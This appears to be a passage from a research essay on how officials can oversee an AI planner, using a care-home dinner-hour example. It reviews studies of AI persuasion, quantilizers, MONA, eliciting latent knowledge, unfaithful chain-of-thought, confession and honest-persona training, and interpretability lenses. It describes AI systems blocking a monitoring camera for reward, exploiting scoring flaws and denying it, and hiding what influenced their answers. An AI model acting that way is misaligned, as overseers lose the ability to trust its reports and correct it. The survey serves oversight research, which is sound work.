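The size of reviewers' errors also depends on how well an AI can argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

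AI systems moved people's ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. Debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

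The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. In the first experiment, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

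The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But officials might make decisions they can't reverse before the effect fades, such as signing a building contract within a week of reading the AI's account.

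The experiments show what AI systems can do when researchers instruct them to persuade, but an AI asked to explain a plan might not argue in the same way. The participants were also paid volunteers giving opinions on policy, while officials can take weeks and consult experts. Still, the results suggest a simple precaution: limit how much the AI may write and how quickly it may answer. A short account has less room for useful facts, though, and might omit the paragraph about dinner.

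### Searching less hard

The officials could also accept the first plan that scores above a set threshold. With a threshold of 2 in the model with independent normal errors, they would look at about 13 plans on average, and the accepted plan would have a V of about 1.3. The best-looking of 1,000 plans had a V of 2.3, so they would give up about one point of value. But they would be much less exposed to heavy-tailed errors and to bad plans that are hard to judge, because both do most of their harm at very high scores.

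This protection depends on the order in which officials see the plans. If the AI sorts them by expected approval, the first acceptable plan is also the most appealing one. Repeated revision has a similar effect. If the officials reject 50 versions and the AI adjusts each new one to their latest complaint, the version they finally approve may resolve the real problems or may just omit any mention of them.

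A *quantilizer* puts a more exact limit on the search. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it in 2016. It needs a source of ordinary plans, such as the plans that human officials would write. It ranks these plans by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1 percent.

A quantilizer can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original source. If human officials would write a ruinous plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent would choose one at most once in 10,000. This guarantee holds whatever the errors in the score, even if nobody knows which plans are ruinous. In the normal model, the quantilizer's choice would have an average V of about 1.9, so it would lose less value than accepting the first plan above 2.

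The guarantee depends on how good the source of plans is. If human officials routinely forget about mealtimes, the quantilizer's plans will routinely leave them out too. It also can't choose a brilliant plan that no human official would write. The risk adds up over many decisions, since 10,000 choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, would lead to at least one disaster about 63 percent of the time.

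Developers use a related safeguard in RLHF, where they penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure this change with KL divergence, which compares how likely the new and old models are to give each answer. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty offers no guarantee when errors in the score have a heavy tail. For example, a model could raise its average score by 1 by giving an answer with a score of a million once in a million times. The penalty would be tiny because the model's behaviour would hardly have changed, yet its answers would be no better. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it ignores how far a score lies above the cutoff.

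### Changing what earns a reward

Designers could also reward the explanation separately from the plan. One program would use U to choose a plan, without considering how people will react. Another would explain it and be rewarded when readers could then correctly answer questions about the plan's consequences. Neither program would be rewarded for approval, so neither would have an incentive to make the plan look better than it is.

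Somebody would have to know the correct answers to those questions. Designers could test the explainer on old plans with known results, but a new care system has no such plans yet. They would also have to choose the questions, and might leave out dinner again. Some predictions also come true because people read them, so an explainer rewarded for accuracy could do well by telling Yudkowsky's patient that he will soon be dead. And people may reject a plan chosen without regard to their approval, so the officials should expect to turn down more plans than if the AI had tried to please them.

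The last approach changes how an AI learns to do a task with many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for what happens later. Suppose the AI surveys residents, drafts a plan and submits it. If surveys with leading questions tend to be followed by approval, training will favour them, even though nobody would have approved of the questions themselves.

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to prevent this, called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA rewards each step when the AI takes it, based partly on whether an overseer expects the step to be useful later. What happens later doesn't affect the reward. The officials would score the survey when they read it, before any plan existed, so a later approval could not add to the reward for leading questions.

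In one of the team's experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training encouraged it to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA avoided this. In another, a simulated agent had to push a single box into a hole while monitored by a camera. It learned to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes and collect extra reward when trained the ordinary way, but not when trained with MONA.

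These settings were small and simple, and the method has a drawback even when it works. An AI trained this way can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see the point of its early steps. The officials might give a low score to a survey question about what time residents ate when they were 40, although the answers would have shown how much they care about choosing their own mealtimes. MONA also offers no protection within a single step. If the AI writes the plan and the case for it in the same step, training can still favour whatever wording persuades the officials to approve it.

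## Whether the AI's report matches its reasoning

An AI that gains nothing from approval can still give the wrong reason for a plan. If it schedules dinner early to save on kitchen staff, it might tell the officials that eating early helps some residents sleep. Even if this is true, it is a *justification*, a reason for readers to accept the early dinner, rather than a faithful explanation of why the AI chose it.

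### Justifications and logs

In an old online discussion of oracles, someone asked what would change if an oracle gave a detailed rationale for everything it told people. Another participant pointed out that this could mean two things, and imagined asking for a microbe that makes healthy bacon. The oracle could supply the genome and a document explaining how well the microbe makes bacon, but readers would still wonder what else the microbe does. Or the oracle could list every design it had considered, why it rejected each one and the procedure that produced the list, which would be far more than people could check.

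The first participant then proposed an independent auditor. The oracle's architecture would log all its reasoning automatically, and a separate program outside the oracle's control would answer questions about the logs at any level of detail. The officials could ask only about the dinner hour. The sceptic worried that a clever oracle might follow a line of reasoning whose logs would mislead a simple auditor. The first participant replied that the logs would also show the oracle planning such a trick.

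That answer assumes the auditor can understand the logs. Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI" would leave a readable log, because it scores each action with a known utility function. A neural network's log consists of billions of numbers, and designers would have to train another program to put them into words. They would then need to check whether that program's output was an accurate translation or only a plausible one.

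### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this problem. *Latent knowledge* is what a model has worked out but does not show in its output.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond with a camera and many mechanical devices. An AI model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of device actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to a video they like.

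Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The video would look the same as if the diamond were safe. Extra cameras would help, but the search could find actions that fool those as well.

To predict the video correctly, however, the model must have calculated that the camera would show something false. The designers therefore add a *reporter* to the system, which uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on answers that people have labeled as right in simple cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't follow.

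Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do perfectly on the simple cases. A *direct translator* finds what the model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when something happens that people would misjudge:

| What happens | Label people give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
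|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and people can tell | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it, and people can tell | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it, and the video fools people | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the designers leave out cases like the last one, training on the labels favours neither reporter, but if they include such cases, training penalises the translator's correct answers.

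More labels from the same people can't change this. People see the material v but not the model's internal calculations z, so their label y(v) depends only on v. A perfect human simulator computes y(v), so it matches every label, including the mistaken ones. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, training counts 10 errors for a perfect translator and none for the simulator.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

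The designers could get better labels from someone who knows what really happened. Christiano and colleagues consider a person who operates the vault, deliberately fools an observer and then supplies the true label. Suppose the vault's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will miss the trick, so a reporter that simulates this observer will get the label wrong, while a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, will get it right. Even that second reporter would miss a trick based on physics that no person knows.

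AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training may give the vault's model knowledge faster than assistants can explain it to people.

They also looked for ways to penalise the simulator for how it works. A simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning, while a translator only has to locate the relevant facts in the model, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. In a very large model, though, locating the facts could be more complicated than reproducing the person's reasoning.

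Another approach compares the reporter's answers across similar cases. If two robberies are nearly identical and the reporter reports only the one that people could have detected, it is probably simulating human judgment. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a reporter could learn to pass such checks too, but they called their argument "very far from watertight".

ARC rejected a method once it could describe a coherent case, however unlikely, in which the method would fail. Its report therefore shows that accurate answers on cases people can check are not enough to rule out human simulators, but not that ordinary training produces them. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outside solutions, acknowledged that the bad cases may or may not come up in practice. A follow-up, ARC's *Mechanistic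 anomaly detection and ELK*, turned to distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay.

### Asking whether residents would object

Suppose the officials ask the planning oracle, "Would residents object to this plan?" A direct translator would report H, the AI's prediction of how informed people would rate the outcome. A human simulator would report what the officials would conclude from reading the plan. If the officials believe that old people like to eat early, the simulator would answer that residents won't mind. The officials would take this as independent confirmation, although it only repeats their own opinion. This could happen even without selection for persuasive answers, because the reporter only has to imitate its labels.

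Unlike the diamond, residents can speak for themselves, so for homes that opened years ago, designers could label the answers with what residents said after a year instead of what officials had expected. If officials expected no complaints and 60 percent of residents complained, a reporter that simulated the officials would get the answer wrong.

These labels would still allow a reporter that predicts what residents will write on a survey form. That would usually be good enough, but it would mislead the officials if residents were afraid of annoying the staff, or had stopped going out for so long that they no longer missed it. Both groups might tick "satisfied", and the reporter would learn to predict that answer even if the AI had worked out why they ticked it.

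V means what residents would want on informed reflection, which no survey can record. Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside and consider only those with an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows the facts. They note that "How good are the consequences of action A?" is far outside that scope.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow questions may be enough to use powerful AI safely, because people who can get a truthful answer about whether they are safe can leave harder questions of value to their wiser future selves. Waiting is less attractive for an 85-year-old who has to live in the housing in the meantime. The officials can still ask narrow questions, such as when a resident can get a hot meal or how many residents will go outside in an average week. A direct translator could answer those, and the officials could decide for themselves whether they liked the answers.

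### How often models mention what influenced them

Many current language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks like the log that the auditor was supposed to read. Researchers can test whether it is faithful by planting something that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and tested whether models acknowledged the hints that had influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When the Anthropic researchers trained a model in a way that made it exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so in less than 2 percent of cases.

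Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. They included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times in nearly 36,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint.

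It found that the reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. Model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge had a broader standard. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the test, and a planning oracle could score higher or lower than any of these models.

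Young also used another method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
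| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge found that it revealed any reliance on the professor's opinion only about half the time. This difference matters for plan review because an AI could include kitchen costs in a long list of considerations without revealing that it chose the dinner hour because of them. The two hints that the stricter judge scored lowest also resemble influences on a planning oracle, which might lean towards an official's known opinion or its own earlier recommendation.

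Officials would usually read the finished account, not the reasoning behind it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two separately for words related to the hint, using 10,506 cases in which the model gave the suggested wrong answer:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
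| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets a similar gap as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That goes further than the evidence, because the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask them to explain it, and the search also counted common words such as "source" and "evaluation". The gap is still a good reason for officials to ask for the reasoning as well as the account, especially since it varied so much between models. One model left the hint out of its answer in 19.6 percent of cases after mentioning it in its reasoning, and another did so in 94.7 percent.

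*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard tests without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. Models that reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

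The officials could run a similar test on the care plan by telling the oracle to assume that early meals have no effect on sleep, then asking for a new plan. If dinner stays at half past five, sleep was probably not the reason. If dinner moves later when they tell the oracle to assume that kitchen staff cost nothing, the reason was probably cost. This test doesn't depend on the AI's honesty about its reasons, but the officials have to guess which reasons to try.

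Young's questions all had factual answers, so his results don't show how openly a model would describe the values behind a recommendation. These experiments also concern a different kind of omission, in which the model leaves out something that influenced its answer. The residents' say over their own day had no influence on the care plan, so even a faithful account would omit it, as would a breakdown of the plan's scores. So a mismatch report also has to draw on what the AI knows about people's values but didn't use.

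### Training models to admit what they did

Developers can also train a model to report on its own conduct. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a method they call *confessions*. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation. The same paper reports that the method missed few cases of misbehaviour.

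Honesty about one kind of fault may also carry over to others. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When later questioned about sabotage tasks, the models were more likely to confess hidden objectives, even when their instructions pressured them to conceal these.

These experiments dealt with factual errors and misconduct. In the housing plan, the AI followed U exactly, so an honest confession would list no violations. Designers would have to ask the AI to report where its plan departs from what people want, and reward it for accurate reports. They could check the reports only where they already knew what people wanted, so training could again favour a human simulator.

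Dietz and colleagues tried to avoid rewarding a model for simulating its readers. They trained an "honest persona", a set of extra adjustments to a language model that stay off while it answers and switch on afterwards to review the answer. Training the persona therefore can't change the original answer. The persona bases its review on the text and the model's internal calculations.

The training examples were produced by giving a model the same task under neutral instructions and under instructions that encouraged misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews after seeing both sets of instructions and both answers. An outside reader would have seen only one answer, so simulating that reader would not always be enough to predict the review.

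They tested the method on a version of the Llama 3.3 model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a scoring program and to deny doing so. For example, the model added countries' populations to its answers because the scoring program supposedly gave higher scores to answers that included them.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
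| The model itself, without the persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The best honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer, which may explain part of its lower score. The written reviews are better evidence that the persona had access to hidden knowledge, because they often named the invented flaws, which nobody could have known from the answer alone. Another version of the persona, trained without anything related to exploiting scores, did equally well overall.

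The persona was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless Dietz and colleagues trained it on them specifically. They suggest that a model may produce a false figure without registering that it is false. A planning oracle could likewise fail to report a neglected value if nothing in its calculations marked the value as neglected. The persona was also vulnerable to an automated attacker that targeted the review itself with a general prompt, which took about four attempts on average to get a harmful answer approved.

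Even accuracy this high would produce many false alarms in a long plan. Suppose 4 of the care plan's 400 provisions conceal a mismatch, and a reviewer is as accurate as the best persona. The reviewer would flag about 4 of those and about 19 of the 396 harmless provisions, so roughly five of every six warnings would be false. The officials could still check the 23 flagged provisions much faster than all 400.

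### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also examine a model's calculations without asking it anything. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a tool that turns internal states into lists of words. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, h. The tool, called the *Jacobian lens*, calculates

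scores = softmax(W × norm(J h))

J is the average effect of a small change in h on the model's final layer, at the current word and later ones, across 1,000 texts. W converts the final layer into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The other two operations rescale the numbers. The highest-scoring words are those that h generally makes the model more likely to produce, even if the model never produces them in this conversation.

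The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please a flawed scoring program, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. It also found signs that a model had noticed a bug or recognised that it was in a test. These words appear to reflect states the model uses. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed those states, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning.

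An auditor could use the lens while the oracle explains the dinner hour. If the explanation is about sleep but "cost" and "staff" score highly inside the model, the auditor would have a reason to ask more questions. But a list of words doesn't show how they are connected. "Cost" might score highly because cost was the deciding reason, or because the oracle had just rejected a more expensive plan.

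The basic version of the lens also covers only single words and word fragments, not phrases such as "residents lose their say over the day". Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the relevant states only approximately and incompletely. Most of a model's processing lies outside those states. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to how people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The calculation that ranked the housing plan first might be in the processing that the lens doesn't reach.

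In one experiment that did involve values, they trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its internal states. Removing those states largely reversed the improvement. The experiment measured the model's behavior, so it doesn't show whether the lens could find a value that the model has learned people hold but doesn't account for in its plans.

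Researchers could test that more directly by deliberately omitting something people value, such as control over mealtimes, from a planning model's training objective, so that they know the right answer. They could first confirm that the model predicts people's objections to fixed mealtimes, then check whether a confession, an honest persona or the lens reveals the conflict. Even a method that passed this test might not find accidental omissions or work when people disagree about the value.

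They would also need to check how the model describes the conflict, as well as whether it raises an alarm. In many of Dietz and colleagues' tests, the honest persona accurately described how the model had exploited the scoring program, then argued that this was legitimate and passed the answer. An AI could likewise report that residents will no longer choose when they eat, and conclude that they lose nothing important. An official who read only the conclusion would approve the plan without seeing the description that could have led them to disagree.

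## How well people judge flagged plans, alone and with AI help

Even if the AI's report on the care plan is truthful and includes the mismatch over the fixed dinner hour, the officials still have to decide whether the residents' loss of control over their meals is bad enough to change the plan. Researchers have mostly studied simpler decisions, in which people see an AI's answer to a question, often with an explanation, and judge whether the answer is right.

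### Explanations that increase agreement

In early studies that reported better decisions when an AI explained its advice, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more would raise their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

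Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88 percent. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, this kind of explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

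The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved people's accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less because its mistakes about books were easy to see. Similarly, officials who know care homes well might notice a bad argument about them.

The researchers also tried showing people reasons for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. They had a reason to doubt the AI's answer but still had to work out the right one.

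### Making a mistake easy to check

People may accept bad advice because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to find the real exit among four, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only its choice of exit, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

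The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. The drawn route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. It reduced overreliance in 50 by 50 mazes, because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, left, up" helped no more than no explanation. Paying people 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent also reduced overreliance.

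In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The fifteen people who saw it accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. This exploratory test was very small, but it is the closest to a mismatch report, which also marks the place to check. However, an official who sees the dinner hour marked in blue has to decide whether it matters, while a route through a wall is simply wrong.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation made the answer easy to check, and in all five people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The other 24 explanations didn't make the answer easy to check, and most only described how the AI had reached it. Of these, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining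 three did, but in those cases people also outperformed the AI when they saw only its answer and confidence. This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves when the results were already available, so it isn't an independent test.

They also argue that for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. If the AI says the kitchen closes at half past six, the officials can look this up in the plan, whatever made the AI mention it.

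Another of Fok and Weld's examples suggests how to write the report. An AI must say which of three maze exits is nearest, and it draws the shortest route to the one it chose. People can see that the route works, but not that it is the shortest of the three. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to every exit would help. Likewise, the officials would learn more from seeing the fixed-hours plan beside the version that lets residents choose their hours, with the cost of each and a description of an ordinary evening under each.

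### Recent studies of AI answers and agents

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had no way to check. They showed high school graduates eight very difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Each of five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation:

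| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.9% | about 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | about 58% | 58.3% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | about 52% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | about 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | about 47% | 60.4% |

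The figures for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns, because half of the answers were wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion is too strong, because people who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The clearer result is that all five groups did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

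Links to sources may help more than explanations alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones. In another experiment, 400 people saw a permanent warning, highlights on words the model was unsure of, or advice that only implied its answer. Each method reduced overreliance in some conditions, but people generally didn't get better at knowing when to rely on the AI. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) finds that justifications become easier to check only when they draw on suitable outside information. For the dinner hour, that information could be complaints from homes that already serve dinner early.

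People also have trouble checking longer pieces of work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing AI agents ran tests and looked at the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Participants were about as confident on tasks where they caught few defects as on tasks where they caught many, so an official's confidence would be a poor guide to how well she had checked the plan.

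Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in the long record of its actions, and their idea of a correct result changed as they worked. In plan review, such a change may be an improvement, as when an official first wants the cheapest safe plan but realises, when she reads about dinner, that she wants something else. But it may also mean that her verdict depends on what she happened to read first.

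### How order and wording change a verdict

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Seventy-two percent of participants chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it.

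Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people saw moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. Their study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged dilemmas such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man in front of it to save five. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

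In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the effects of order and wording on judgments, using a version of the disease problem. Philosophers were again no less susceptible than other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. Participants who reported expertise on the issue, or a stable opinion about it before the experiment, did no better.

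These dilemmas are artificial, and people often feel torn about them. In 2016, the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton re-examined the evidence on wording and concluded that moral intuitions were much more reliable than critics had inferred from it. An official who is horrified by locked bedroom doors will probably object to them wherever they appear in the report. Order and wording matter more when she could reasonably decide either way, as with when to serve dinner.

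The official is therefore saying yes to one description of the plan. If the report begins with a woman who lay on the floor for nine hours after a fall, a fixed dinner time may seem a small sacrifice for closer monitoring. The official may refuse the same plan if the report begins with the woman who finds the kitchen closed at eight, even though both versions could be true and include all the same facts.

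The officials could find out how much the reading order matters by dividing into groups. Suppose 20 of them read about falls first and 14 approve the plan, while another 20 read about dinner first and 7 approve. Overall, 21 of the 40 approve, a narrow majority, but approval is 70 percent in the first group and 35 percent in the second, a large enough gap to suggest that the order matters. The officials should treat the question as unsettled and discuss it again, since averaging the two groups would not show what either would want on informed reflection.

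### What happens when output doubles

These experiments gave people a few questions and time to think about them, but an AI could send the officials a revised care plan every morning. Software companies already face a similar problem, because AI writes code much faster than people can review it.

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that become part of the product once someone merges them. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company had labelled about 90 percent of new pull requests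 as AI-authored.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The shares in the table imply that the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by roughly two-thirds across the company, far less than the total.

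The company's usual measures barely reflected this change. The *merge rate*, the share of pull requests that enter the product, gradually fell from 91 to 85 percent. The *revert rate*, the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because many changes that immediately broke the product would probably have led to more reverts.

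Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate shows how well people reviewed the code. A high merge rate may mean that the code is good, or that reviewers approve it without reading it. People revert a change only if they notice a fault and think the change is worth undoing, so the revert rate misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises, if pull requests rise faster. He and colleagues estimate that AI use increased reverts per developer 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times.

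If the officials tracked only how many approved plans they later withdrew, the fixed dinner hour would look like a success. It wouldn't cause an accident or break equipment, and residents who disliked it might complain only to their families.

Human review of code has held steady in some settings and declined in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research and development. People continued to review about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI authorship. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For "fleet operators", contributors whose work shows especially heavy automation, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent, or to 40 percent among continuously active projects. People also wrote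 fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing large amounts of code. However, developers with too much to review may be more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't prove that AI review is useless.

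### AI critics and smaller questions

An AI critic can look for faults in the plan and list them for the officials. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model they had trained to find mistakes in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

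AI critics could also help people review plans, but some of their claims would be harder to check than a reported bug, which a programmer can test by running the code. If a critic says residents of a planned home will feel imprisoned, the officials can check whether the doors would lock, but they can't check how people will feel there before it is built.

A critic may also make the officials' opinions more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a research paper, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The difference could be chance, since the comparison covers only one paper and four people in each group. Still, some officials should record their opinions before they read the critique, because their judgements won't be independent if they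 have all read the same objections.

Another method, *decomposition*, divides a large judgement into smaller ones. Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it in 2021 to train a model to summarise books. The model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each stage without reading the whole book. About 5 percent of the final summaries matched the quality of human ones, but many read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

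The officials could ask whether residents can get a hot meal after seven, whether they need permission to go out, and who decides when visitors leave. Answering each question is easier than judging the whole plan. But an official might accept thirty small restrictions one at a time and still be appalled by a life under all of them. The officials therefore need a final question about the combined effect, such as what a resident can still decide for herself on an ordinary day.

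### A debate about dinner

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems by rewarding the winner. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one.

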